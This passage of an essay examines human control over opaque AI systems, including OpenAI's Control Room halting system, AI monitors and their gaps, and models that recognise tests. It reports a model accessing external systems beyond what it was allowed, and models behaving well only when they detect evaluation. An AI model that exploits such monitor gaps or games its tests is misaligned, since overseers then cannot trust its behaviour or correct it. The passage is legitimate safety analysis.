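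Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for control instead. *Tracking* means that the system demonstrably and verifiably responds to the relevant human moral reasons. *Tracing* means that the way the system reaches its decisions is connected to the technical and moral understanding of people involved with it. Because many people build and use such a system, only some of them need this understanding.

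The screening network meets the tracking condition if it flags women because of signs of disease, and if its balance between missed cancers and false alarms matches the importance that doctors and patients attach to each. A network that reacts to a mark printed by one X-ray machine fails the condition even when its answer is right. Meeting the condition "verifiably" is hard, because tests reveal a shortcut only if somebody thinks to test for it. Whether the network meets the tracing condition depends largely on what counts as understanding. A physicist at the hospital may know which images the network learned from, where it does badly and how its mistakes affect patients, and may have agreed to answer for its use. The hospital can trace the decisions of an opaque network if that is enough, but not if she must also be able to say why the network flagged a particular woman.

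Wood and Rebera accept that an operator can understand a system in some sense without seeing inside it. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who can tell from small cues what the animal is about to do. They do not think this makes opaque systems safe in general, and their default is not to deploy one. But they allow exceptions to conserve good judgment, which they treat as a limited resource. For example, a commander facing attacks on several fronts might soon be too overloaded to think clearly. If she has no simpler system and no subordinate to spare, she could give an opaque system a narrow task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, and save her judgment for decisions about people.

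The comparison with animals is less reassuring than it looks, because a handler works with one animal for years, while a supplier may replace a network within months. Wood and Rebera point out that retraining can make a system obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. Their exception also relies on a person under great strain to judge how severe that strain is. It would be safer for her superiors to decide beforehand which tasks she may hand over, and Wood and Rebera do want superiors to withhold such systems from officers who lack the necessary judgment.

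### Opaque models and the aims of science

Humphreys feared that people would lose control over knowledge. Telescopes and other instruments had long ago taken over some of the work of human senses, but scientists could still put the results into their own terms. He thought computers might go much further and become a new scientific authority. People can check and correct what a computer does as long as they can translate it into the concepts of their field. But a deep network constructs its own internal representations, and Humphreys suspected that some of these refer to aspects of the world that people may never be able to interpret. Scientists could then neither assess nor correct the results by their own standards.

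In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, the philosopher Emanuele Ratti replies by adapting the two conditions for meaningful control to science. A scientific tool satisfies tracking if its behavior conforms to the field's standards, and tracing if some scientist can use those standards to explain how a result came about. Biologists have both kinds of control over PCR, a method for copying DNA, because they have benchmarks for each step and can explain how the steps led to the outcome. Control in this sense comes in degrees.

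Ratti argues that opacity removes control for some goals but not others, and his main example is cancer genomics. Biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops need to know which genes and proteins take part and how each affects the next, so they would have to match the parts of a model, and the relations between those parts, with things in the cell. Ratti considers this impossible for the models that predict best, because they use so many features. Other biologists want to sort tumours into molecular types. They can check whether each type a model produces is a stable condition by comparing it with clinical and laboratory measurements. They keep control for this purpose because they do not have to translate the model's workings.

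The example is convincing within its scope, but the two goals are not always separate. Doctors want to know a tumour's type largely because they hope it will help them choose a treatment, and whether a treatment works better for one type than another is a question about intervention. A comparison with existing measurements may not answer that question. A clinical trial could, without anyone having to interpret the model, so Ratti's conclusion still holds, though the standard of evidence is higher than his example suggests.

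He also thinks that Humphreys looked too narrowly at the inside of the network. People choose the problem, the data and the measure of success, and each choice expresses a view of what matters. One measure that he mentions is the F-beta score, which combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the model finds:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

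A larger β gives recall more weight. Suppose the hospital screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and is choosing between two settings of its network. The strict setting flags 300 women and finds 48 of the cancers. The lenient one flags 400 and finds 54.

| Setting | Precision | Recall | F with β = 1 | F with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16.0% | 80% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Lenient | 13.5% | 90% | 0.23 | 0.74 |

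The strict setting scores higher if β is 1, and the lenient setting scores higher if β is 5. To choose β, someone has to decide how many healthy women the hospital may worry in order to find six more cancers. No fact about the network can settle that decision, but people can fully inspect it, however opaque the network is.

Ratti concedes that biologists who adopt opaque models may drift towards questions that suit the tool. These models are good at prediction and classification but poor at supporting explanations of mechanisms, which molecular biologists have traditionally sought. A defender of Humphreys could say that scientists who change their aims because of what their machines can do have been pushed from the centre. Ratti concludes that control is only partial, and adds that every scientific method probably influences its users' aims in this way. How much is lost depends on whether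 biologists also keep looking for mechanisms, and on whether research into reading trained networks eventually makes Humphreys's translation possible.

### Setting and reaching goals

Many discussions of AI treat control as control over a machine. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Chin and colleagues start instead from what people want. In their example, a farmer with a good harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes outcomes that are certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. It also excludes luck, so a lottery winner did not control winning.

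Besides a control loop and requisite variety, Chin and colleagues require that whoever is in control can set and change goals, and that the goals of the different parts of an organisation fit together. The hospital might decide that it wants to find fewer of the slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone, but it cannot pursue that goal if its contract lets only the supplier change the threshold. Goals may also conflict. The supplier would like to advertise a high detection rate, which it can raise by flagging harmless tumours, while the hospital wants fewer women to die.

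On this account, control does not require a transparent model. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that doesn't control its drivers' every action but gets its parcels delivered on time by setting routes and schedules and paying bonuses. Nor is it enough to be able to shut a model down. The hospital can switch off its network whenever it likes, so it has not lost control in OpenAI's sense. But if no radiologists are left to read the images, switching off the network ends the screening programme, so the hospital has lost control of screening. This can happen without the network gaining any control. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts that lose control because they receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can deal with.

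The definition is incomplete because it lets people decide for themselves what counts as plausible and reliable. A hospital that stops trying to find small tumours because its network cannot detect them will reach its remaining goals and can still call itself in control. The definition also doesn't require the goals to be good. If the hospital meets its target for the whole population while its network misses far more cancers among Black women, it is in control by the standard of Chin and colleagues, since it set a goal and reached it, but not by that of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because the network does not respond to an obvious moral reason. People who say that an opaque system is "under control" should therefore say whose goals they mean.

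### How OpenAI halts and reviews its models

Developers of the largest models have to control them before fully understanding them, and in 2026 some described how they do it. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* announced a central system that tracks the jobs running on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

A Chinese news report on the announcement, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a problem, the monitoring system can raise an alarm or send the job's ID to Control Room. The next time that job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not. A cache between the order and the check causes the delay of up to 35 seconds, and OpenAI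 is trying to remove it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, all requests from the connected jobs fail until it is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models.

People can halt a model without understanding it, and Ashby's law helps explain why halting is so attractive. The law limits what a response can achieve when its result depends on conditions, as the result of each heater setting does. Halting a model has the same result whatever the model was doing, which is that it produces no further output, so this one response can deal with dangers that nobody has foreseen.

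The halt cannot undo what has already happened. The 35 seconds begin when a person or program decides to stop the job, so an agent that sends two commands a second could send another 70 after that decision, and any number before it. The halt also depends on the monitoring that triggers it. Written reasoning can omit what drove an answer, as Young's experiments with hints showed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, classifiers also monitor the model's internal state and pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator. The expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model runs it monitors. OpenAI thus uses some evidence from inside its models, though it needs only a warning sign, not an explanation.

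Later in November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. Frontier training now runs in isolated environments with no live internet access, and a model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage. These changes came after an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing that summer, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

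OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 rulebook that the company began to rewrite in August 2026, has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards. The company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. This helps with tracing because it makes particular people responsible for understanding the risks and answering for the choice, though all of them belong to the company that wants to release the model.

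Reviewers also need documents to assess. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that Kroll recommends and calls assurance cases. OpenAI describes this ideal as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can usually argue from known materials and loads, but OpenAI has no comparable theory of what training will produce, so its safety cases must rely more on tests and containment.

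Microsoft has approached control by writing rules for how a model should behave. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rules are clear, but a model trained on them might still behave otherwise, and Microsoft would have to test for that.

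### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model, unlike a boiler, may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can often detect a test from the wording of the task. Amodei's argument for inspecting models from the inside depends on this possibility.

Suppose researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault. A faulty model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the scenarios that it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. A sound model never misbehaves. The researchers run 100 scenarios and see nothing wrong. The probability of a fault is now

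0.1 × q ÷ (0.1 × q + 0.9)

where q is the chance that a faulty model would get through all 100 scenarios without misbehaving.

| Share of tests the faulty model recognises | q | Probability of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 | 0.07% |
| 90% | 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61 | 6.3% |
| All | 1 | 10% |

If the model recognises nine tests in ten, the researchers need about 1,000 scenarios to learn as much as they would from 100 if it recognised none. If it recognises every test, no number of scenarios will help. The researchers also don't know what share of the tests the model recognises, since its output may not show this.

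OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discussed awareness of testing together with whether test results hold outside the test. The company supplements fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios, but it finds a fault only after the model has acted on it. Awareness of testing does not weaken ordinary tests of a screening network, which cannot detect that an image comes from a test set.

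Researchers can also use interpretability to check why a model behaves well. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic examined whether the model behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them. It reported the results in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Researchers looked for patterns of internal activity associated with artificial or suspicious scenarios, then suppressed some of them and ran tests again. In some cases the model misbehaved more often, which suggests that recognising the tests had contributed to its good behaviour. Anthropic still judged that the model generally behaved safely even when it did not seem to suspect a test.

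An outside test could not easily have produced this finding, because the model's replies might not have changed until researchers altered its internal activity. The researchers only needed to find a few relevant patterns and show that changing them changed the behaviour, which did not require a complete account of the network. But suppressing part of a network may disrupt it in ways unrelated to tests, and the model could also have recognised a test through activity that nobody had found. This kind of audit can therefore reveal that good behaviour depends on recognising a test, but if the behaviour stays good, the researchers may simply not have suppressed everything that mattered.
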